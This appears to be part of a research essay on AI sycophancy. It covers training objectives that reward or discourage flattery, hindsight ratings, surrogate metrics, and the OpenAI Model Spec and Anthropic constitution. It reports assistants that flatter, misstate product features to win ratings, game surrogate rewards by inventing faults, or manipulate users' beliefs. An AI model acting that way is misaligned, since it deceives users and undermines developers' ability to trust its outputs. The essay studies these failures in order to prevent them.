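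| Weight | Candid reply (either measure) | Flattering reply, scored by accuracy | Flattering reply, scored by self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Which outcome a developer measures matters more than how far ahead they measure it. With the wrong measure, giving long-term outcomes more weight would increase flattery's advantage.

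Even with the right measure, small long-term effects are hard to train for. For the candid reply to score higher, the weight on delayed outcomes must exceed the approval it loses divided by the later benefit it brings. If the two replies differed by only 0.03 in their delayed outcomes instead of 0.15, the weight would have to exceed 3.3. At that weight, an error of 0.03 in the forecast would shift the score by 0.10, as much as the difference in approval. The developer would be relying most on the forecast when it was least able to distinguish the two replies.

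### What "long-term value" came to mean

Recommender systems, which pick videos, posts and products for people, have been through a similar change. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms first designed them to increase clicks, views and likes. When platforms saw that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back.

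Some of these systems use almost the same formula. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one that uses a weighted sum of predictions of immediate and later behaviour. Its developers choose weights that raise retention while holding immediate engagement steady. Under that rule, an assistant could be candid with the bookkeeper only if it made up for the lost approval elsewhere. *GenRec* (2026) describes Netflix's recommender, which is designed for "long-term member satisfaction". Long-term measures are noisy and slow to arrive, so the recommender relies on estimates of how strongly each kind of viewing has correlated with later outcomes in past data.

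*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about forecasting long-term effects from early data. The standard problem is to use a week of clicks and likes to predict a change's effect on daily users six months later. The paper notes that chatbot companies may face a similar problem. The experts agreed that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what people see.

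| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one for clickbait | Activity mostly up after one month | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

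Like clickbait, flattery pleases people now and may put them off later, so even a company that cares only about usage might have a reason to reduce it. But all three later effects are also measures of usage, and heavy use of an assistant can be a bad sign for the user. The bookkeeper will keep using the assistant if she can't finish a paragraph without asking for a verdict, and the company will lose her as a user if she learns to judge her own endings and stops asking.

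Platforms can also rank content using signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came from an earlier workshop, described "much unrealized potential" in these signals and listed obstacles to using them widely, such as the quantity and quality of the data.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Developers could ask users to rate an assistant after they have seen how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A shopper who rates the assistant immediately has to guess how her purchase will turn out, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by exaggerating. The researchers had a language model play the shopper, choose a product, and find out whether it was suitable before rating the assistant. They trained one assistant on these hindsight ratings and another on immediate ones. In one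 test, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the truth.

They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other and rate it twice.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
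| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The assistants' first ratings were almost identical, although one had often misled people. That is good evidence for using hindsight where a buyer can check the result against a list of requirements. The bookkeeper's case is harder because the simulation would have to predict how months of praise affect a beginner's opinion of her own work, which researchers don't know themselves. If the simulating model had learned the popular belief that praise helps people's careers by building their confidence, its simulated bookkeepers would rate the flattery well in hindsight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold in several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

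Real users can also give delayed ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations, and asked again when they opened a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip. Over two weeks, participants rated 71 of 182 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell (*p* = 0.045). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

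The study shows that people will give such ratings, but its result on trust is weak. The researchers tested five qualities, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The method also needs an event to trigger the second question, such as a rejection email from a magazine, and no such event occurs when a writer stops trusting her own judgement.

Hindsight ratings fail when the conversation has changed the person giving them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude users had adopted distorted beliefs, often with serious consequences, and most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. If an assistant convinces the bookkeeper that she is a genius, she will probably still rate it highly three months later. Developers would need an editor's scores for her stories as well as her own opinion of the advice.

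### Early signs of a later outcome

Waiting three months for every result would make training very slow, so developers will look for early signs that predict the result, which statisticians call surrogates. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the key assumption that, once researchers know the surrogates and people's characteristics before treatment, also knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help them predict the outcome. Suppose that writers who revise soon after a reply judge their work more accurately three months later. Revising is a valid surrogate only if the assistant affects their judgement solely by changing whether they revise. If flattery also makes the bookkeeper stop showing her stories to friends, the surrogate misses that harm.

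Conscientious people may also revise more and judge better regardless of what the assistant does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind make a change look more beneficial than it is. They can also produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the early sign but worsens the later outcome.

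Training adds to the danger because it reinforces any behavior that raises the surrogate. An expert at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a platform where activity after seven days had predicted activity after 60 days. A team could raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without any lasting benefit. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for revisions could invent faults in the bookkeeper's draft.

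Developers can check surrogates only by comparing them with the results of long experiments. *PROXIMA* (2026) summarizes a study of 200 experiments at Netflix, where forecasts from the first 14 days matched the results after 63 days 95% of the time. But their precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five of the changes that the forecasts favoured would have failed on the later results. The workshop's experts added that learning a set of surrogates from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates, so five surrogates would require at least five trials like the three-month study proposed earlier. Surrogates that worked for one kind of change, such as a new tone, might also give wrong forecasts for another, such as a longer memory.

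Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, but flattery makes people feel competent whether or not they are. They also suggest counting it as a success when an assistant helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone. That is harder to fake, because researchers can test it by taking the assistant away.

Anderson and colleagues propose signs that developers could score in a single reply, such as whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to consider another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. The sign about perspective has some support from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, in which the sycophantic chatbot rarely mentioned the other person's side. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would still have to check all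 these signs against outcomes that matter.

### Limits on unwarranted praise

A developer could avoid forecasting by limiting unjustified agreement. Anderson and colleagues want training to set explicit bounds on it instead of weighing it against everything else in one score. In the bookkeeper's case, the developer might train the assistant to get the highest training score it can, as long as it rates her story no more than half a point above the same story from a stranger. If it gives the stranger's copy 6 out of 10 and hers 8, the limit rules out the flattering reply whatever weights the score uses, even if the developer had mistakenly chosen self-esteem as the outcome.

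The limit depends on a good definition of "unwarranted", so it would need editors' ratings too, like the story test described earlier. The assistant could also shift to flattery that the test doesn't measure. For example, it might mention a story's three true strengths and leave out the muddled ending, and in Chandra and colleagues' model, selected truths were enough to mislead a careful user. If a developer penalized praise too heavily, the assistant could call a good story adequate. Still, a limit requires the fewest assumptions about the future, so developers could adopt it before anyone has run a long trial.

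### Crediting one reply among hundreds

Some harms don't appear in any single reply. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer any one time, but after weeks of such answers, the user may still be putting off an honest look at the situation. Their most expensive proposal is therefore to compare whole conversations and reward those that leave people with less regret or a clearer view of their situation.

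Developers then have to work out which replies earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. In a common method, the assistant has several conversations from the same starting point. When a conversation ends better than the group's average, every word the assistant wrote in it receives equal credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this signal "temporally flat", because an error and its later repair get the same credit. If all the conversations end equally well, the assistant learns nothing from them. *EIBench* (2026), which concerns emotional support, adds that one final score can't show which turns helped and which hurt.

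Training an assistant on users' thumbs-up clicks doesn't ensure that it serves their long-term interests. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks or good night, so a model trained on these clicks can learn to favor pleasantries. The chatbot's developers decided against training it directly on predicted clicks.

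A second model could instead forecast the final outcome after each reply and credit the reply with the change. Suppose the forecast for the bookkeeper starts at 0.00, rises to +0.02 after a useful criticism, falls to −0.03 after some flattery, and rises to +0.05 when the assistant corrects itself. The three replies receive +0.02, −0.05 and +0.08, which add up to the overall change of +0.05. The assistant can't gain credit by flattering her just to correct itself later, because the loss from the flattery cancels the gain from undoing it. But Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique only helps distribute credit and doesn't determine the target. If the model forecast her self-esteem, flattery would be rewarded immediately, reply by reply.

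The forecasting model also has to learn from real outcomes, and a single reply barely affects them. Suppose the bookkeeper gets ten replies a night for 90 nights, and together they change her final outcome by 0.10 standard deviations. Each of the 900 replies then contributes about 0.0001 standard deviations on average. By the sample-size formula used for the three-month study, a trial would need about 1.3 billion people in each group to detect the effect of one reply. Her job, her friends and the magazine's editor also affect the outcome, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

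Developers could still learn how an assistant's habits affect users. They could randomly give some users an assistant that always comments on a draft before rewriting it, and others one that rewrites immediately, then compare the groups after three months. This would be slow and would test only a few habits at a time, but developers could attribute differences between the groups to the habit they changed.

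### The objection that this is paternalism

The bookkeeper is an adult who asked for an opinion of her story. Even if all these methods worked, the company would be giving her a reply she likes less, because it predicts that reply will leave her better off. She didn't choose the outcome, she can't see how much weight it gets, and she may never learn that the assistant passed over a reply she would have preferred. The company would be overriding a preference she has expressed for the sake of a benefit that researchers have barely begun to measure. Some people also enjoy flattery without believing it, and they may not need protection.

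There is also no agreed account of a good life to put into the formula. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories and decline to choose among them. These theories would reward different things in the bookkeeper's case.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | What an assistant might reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Pleasure and satisfaction | She enjoys her evenings of writing |
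| Desire-based | Getting what one wants | She gets published, if that is her goal |
| Objective list | Certain goods, wanted or not | She writes something good and keeps her friends |
| Perfectionist | Exercising human capacities well | She becomes disciplined and self-critical |

A company that picked one row would be applying its own answer to an old philosophical dispute in millions of private conversations.

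A worse problem is that an assistant rewarded for what the bookkeeper believes in three months has a reason to steer her beliefs instead of informing her. If she tends to hear every verdict as kinder than it was, the surest way to give her an accurate opinion of a decent story is to call it poor. Like an assistant trained on approval, this one might lie to her, though to improve her rather than to please her. Sharma and colleagues make a related point about values, which they think each person must discover for herself. They argue that an AI that substitutes its value judgements for hers risks disempowering her, even if it is meant to help her.

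This attitude is easy to adopt unintentionally, as Anderson and colleagues' own comparisons show. Their first example of someone worth trusting is a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy, but the company is not a parent to the bookkeeper, who is an adult. Their next two examples, a therapist and a mentor, fit better because adults choose them and can leave.

Defenders of these proposals can answer that ordinary training isn't neutral either, because giving no weight to later outcomes is also a decision about what counts. Companies already make that decision for users without asking them. This weakens the case for keeping current training methods, but it doesn't justify any particular training target.

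#### Goals that users choose

One reply is to let users set the goal. Anderson and colleagues propose letting people choose among three modes: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly justify any pushback by citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorize a system to hold them to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition".

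Letting users choose a mode answers most of the objection, but it protects fewer people. Over half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three, and people who depend on praise may be the least likely to choose the coach. Anderson and colleagues also admit that default settings and the names of the modes will influence what people choose. For example, few users would choose a mode called "harsh", even if they might have liked the same mode under the name "editor".

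#### What users would want on reflection

Another reply appeals to considered preferences, meaning what someone wants after thinking it over. The bookkeeper may want praise tonight but also wish she needed it less. An assistant with memory could give that wish more weight.

A more ambitious precursor of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He wanted a superintelligent AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Laukkonen and colleagues are more cautious, since they don't assume that people's wishes would converge on one coherent answer. Caution also makes sense with individuals, because an assistant that infers what a user "really" wants can justify almost any reply.

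It would be safer for the assistant to ask the user what she wants, and to ask early. After a year of hearing from her assistant that she is a born storyteller, she might sincerely decide that the praise is accurate. A goal she sets before the praise begins is better evidence, provided she can revise it later.

#### Accuracy as a target

Developers can also choose targets, such as accuracy, that help people with very different aims. An accurate opinion of her story is useful to the bookkeeper whether she wants a career, a hobby or a present for her brother. Accuracy isn't completely neutral, since Taylor and Brown would say that some people live better with a generous view of themselves. It also applies only to what someone can check, which excludes her worth as a person.

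To avoid training an assistant to manage its users, developers could hold it to the accuracy of what it says, including what it leaves out, and use changes in users' beliefs only to compare versions of the assistant. The assistant would then gain nothing by telling a writer, for her own good, that her decent story is poor. She would also control which questions it answers, so she could ask it to fix her commas or keep her company after a rejection without hearing a verdict on her talent.

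## Written rules for how an assistant should treat a user's self-image

Besides choosing what to reward, developers write down how they want an assistant to behave and train it to match. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its assistant, Claude, a constitution. Both deal with flattery, honesty and the difference between what a user wants in the moment and what she would want on reflection, though neither is mainly about self-image.

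### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to act for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. None of the five is specifically about how users see themselves, so a rule on self-image has to follow from these general values.

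The most relevant passage in OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is about paternalism. It warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to information she has overlooked or to a chance to think again, and it can raise these points with her. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". In the Spec's example, the assistant can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but she decides whether to send it.

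Under this rule, an assistant could remind the bookkeeper that she once said she wanted to need less praise, but it couldn't call her decent story poor, even if it predicted that doing so would improve her in the long run.

The Spec's default on flattery is still that the model should approach questions objectively. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a narrower rule. Users can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Even the narrower rule covers the bookkeeper, who hopes for a yes but hasn't asked the model to answer as an admirer.

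A rule's level of authority determines how easily a user can switch it off. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), hints in the context can override a "guideline", but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" rule. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in 2026. However, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that style should now depend more on what users prefer.

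That complicates praise, which is partly style and partly judgment. Adding "incredibly" to "beautiful" could pass for a change in tone, but it affected which drawings children at the museum chose. An assistant that remembers the bookkeeper's taste for enthusiasm could inflate its judgments while appearing to change only its style. Under the new Spec, the model should use memories of a user without overgeneralizing from them. This matters because a profile of the user can make models agree more when they shouldn't.

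Companies that build their own apps on OpenAI's models can change most of the defaults too. The commitment not to allow manipulation or the undermining of human autonomy is firmer, because the 2025 Spec applied it to every use of the models and the 2026 revision didn't change it. But the commitment doesn't define manipulation, so it is unclear whether it would stop a companion app from telling lonely customers every night that they are extraordinary.

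### Anthropic's constitution

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution is more explicit about flattery. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them depend on it. Claude should be diplomatic without being dishonest, and must not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present.

The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Claude can also give emotional support while helping the person find other support in her life. Users can ask for blunt feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs that they are at risk. Like the Spec, the constitution addresses self-concept only through honesty and well-being.

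Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. He thinks the Spec's 2026 revision widened this contrast by removing language about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI had classed as style guidance. He considers the removal a mistake because loving humanity is not a style. "Care" is still one of the five values, but in Newsroom America's summary it means attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, as any good professional would.

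The two documents would probably lead to similar replies to most requests. Both allow the assistant to write a glowing blurb if the bookkeeper asks for one, and neither treats "Is it brilliant?" as a request for a blurb.

### Four requests

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The four requests here are harder because the reply the user hopes for conflicts with honesty, care or both. The sample replies are invented.

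| Request | Flattering reply | Harsh reply | Protective reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner asks whether her weak novel is brilliant | "It's brilliant! Publishers will fight over it." | "No, it's dull. Find another hobby." | "No, I don't think it's brilliant. The kitchen argument in chapter two works because nobody says what they mean, but the plot then stalls for a hundred pages, so I'd start there." |
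| A teenager asks for a score out of ten for a photo | "10/10, you're gorgeous!" | "5/10. Your jaw lets you down." | "I don't score anyone's looks, because a number from one photo says very little about a person. Are you choosing a picture for something, or has something made you worry about how you look?" |
| A user says they are worthless | "You're amazing, and everyone is lucky to know you!" | "Then do something you can be proud of." | "That sounds very painful, and I don't believe anyone is worthless. What's been happening, and are you having any thoughts of hurting yourself?" |
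| A worker asks whether an AI-written report shows their talent | "Absolutely. It shows a sharp strategic mind." | "No. Anyone could have typed that prompt." | "The writing is mostly mine, so it can't tell us much about yours. But you chose the question and caught the wrong sales figure, and both improved the report." |

#### The weak novel

Suppose the beginner is the bookkeeper, a year later. The protective reply answers her direct question, then names a strength and a weakness that she can check on the page. "What matters is that you finished it" would be kind but evasive. "Not yet" would soften the answer by implying that the novel will one day be brilliant, which the assistant has no evidence for.

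The harsh reply is no more honest. "Dull" may be fair, but one weak first novel can't show that she should give up writing. If she asks for blunt criticism, the assistant can drop the compliment about the kitchen scene and list more faults, but it still shouldn't predict her future as a writer.

It would be better for the assistant to answer and then ask which chapter she would cut. She wanted an answer, and having to give her own opinion first would be irritating.

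#### The photograph

OpenAI has written more about teenagers' self-image than about adults'. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the assistant should put safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline support, and treat teenagers "like teens", without condescension. It should also take extra care with subjects such as body image and disordered eating. OpenAI was also starting to predict users' ages and planned to apply the teenage protections when it was unsure, which partly addresses the problem that an assistant may not know whether a user is a teenager.

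Refusing is also risky, because a girl who asks for a rating and is told "I don't score anyone's looks" may decide that her score was too low to mention. A protective reply therefore gives a reason that applies to everyone. If she is choosing a profile picture, the assistant can discuss the lighting and background rather than her face. She may still get a score from another app, which no rule for one assistant can prevent.

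An adult has a stronger claim to an answer. ChatGPT's judgements of attractiveness broadly agreed with people's on standard photographs, so a score would have some basis. But "6.5" for one badly lit selfie would be more precise than the evidence allows. The assistant could explain this and let the adult decide whether they still want its impression.

Other companies' apps need their own protections. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers these companies policies for a model that checks content, including one on "Harmful body ideals and behaviors". A filter like this might catch advice to starve or to break a cheekbone. But a reply of just "5/10" contains no body ideal to detect, so the assistant itself has to respond well when a user asks it to rate their looks.

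#### The user who feels worthless

Agreeing would be sycophantic in the strict sense, because it would affirm a view the user has stated. Gushing praise fails because the assistant knows almost nothing about the user, and Swann's work suggests that someone with a very low opinion of themselves will dismiss a compliment that contradicts it. They may also feel that the assistant wasn't listening.

"I don't believe anyone is worthless" is a moral claim, not a finding. An assistant that must be honest can make it only if its developers are willing to have it take that position, and I think they should be. The claim doesn't depend on the user's achievements, so a later failure can't disprove it, whereas "you're amazing" might soon seem false.

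Feelings of worthlessness are a common symptom of depression, which is why the assistant asks about self-harm in its reply. If the user is in danger, safety comes before any question about their self-concept. If they have just had a bad day at work, the assistant can help them look at what happened. They may have made a serious mistake, which the assistant can acknowledge without accepting the conclusion they drew from it.

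#### The AI-written report

According to Newsroom America, honesty in the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model does, which should cover how much of a report it wrote. The flattering reply credits the worker with prose the model wrote. The harsh reply leaves out what the worker contributed, and it is false if most people would have missed the wrong sales figure.

The assistant can describe who did what only if it saw the work being done. If the worker pastes in a finished report and says an AI wrote it, the assistant should ask what they contributed. If the worker wants to know how well they write, they could draft the next summary before seeing the assistant's version.

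### Which principles have evidence behind them

Six principles lie behind the protective replies. Experiments support them to different degrees, and no experiment has tested all six together.

| Principle | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make praise specific and tie it to evidence | Modest praise led children with low self-esteem to explore more, while inflated praise did not | Indirect support, since the experiments varied the strength of praise and not its detail |
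| Judge the work, not the person | Mueller and Dweck found large effects, but later studies found small ones or none | Weak support |
| Be warm without agreeing falsely | Approval influenced people about as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one | Partial support |
| Don't invent rankings | People usually rate themselves lower after comparison with someone better | Conjecture for AI scores |
| Give credit that matches the user's share | People who copied an AI's text felt less ownership of it | Conjecture, since the experiment did not test stating the shares |
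| Let users judge first | Writers who recovered their confidence had asked the chatbot for more reviews | Conjecture, from a correlation |

The rule with the most direct support is to be warm without false agreement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, a sycophantic chatbot lowered people's social satisfaction, but a neutral one with the same instructions about tone did not. This is better evidence about relationships than about self-concept. It may also be hard to keep an assistant warm without flattery, since people found Naveed and Fain's objective assistant less respectful than the flattering ones.

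Two of the conjectures don't depend on an experiment, because an invented ranking and credit for work someone didn't do are false even if they do no harm. Letting users judge first needs more evidence, because the main reason for it is that it might help. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes similar wording for documents like the Spec, in which the AI would be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", and would often ask clarifying questions before giving advice. The proposal acknowledges that this could make an AI annoying or lead it to push an agenda. Developers could test this for writing by having an assistant ask half its users for their own opinion first, then checking after three months whether those users judge their drafts more accurately than the others.

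### Whether written rules change behaviour

Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The 2025 Spec acknowledged that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and Constantin reports the same admission about the 2026 version.

Anthropic has similar trouble with Claude. Willison quotes the company's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These two subjects were exceptions, but people often ask in both whether they are living well. The rates might have been higher without the constitution, so the figures don't show that it had no effect.

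Experiments on training can test this more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested whether the training carried over to different situations. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

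This is encouraging for documents that explain their reasons. It also suggests that training an assistant on the four requests above would be a poor way to protect users. The assistant might learn to handle novels and selfies but still overpraise a man's wedding speech. However, Kutasov and colleagues tested for misbehaviour in dilemmas, and training could affect flattery differently, partly because users reward it.

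Developers therefore shouldn't assume a principle has worked until they have tested the assistant on requests unlike those in its training, even if the training taught the reasons for the principle. These tests should include long conversations and users who push back. If the bookkeeper replies that her friends all loved the novel, the assistant should ask what they liked about it and change its verdict only if their reasons are good.

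### What the law requires

Companies can rewrite their own documents whenever they like, as OpenAI did in October. Laws are harder to change, but the main ones that apply here were written to address harms more extreme than everyday flattery.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, whether through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An app that deliberately convinced insecure teenagers they were ugly in order to sell them surgery might well break these rules. The rules almost certainly don't prohibit overpraising a novel, or most of the flattery that assistants learn unintentionally in training.

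California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, deals mainly with disclosure and safety. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, which is relevant to users who feel worthless. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't restrict flattery or ratings of a child's appearance, so a companion chatbot could rate a 14-year-old's looks 5 out of 10 without violating it.
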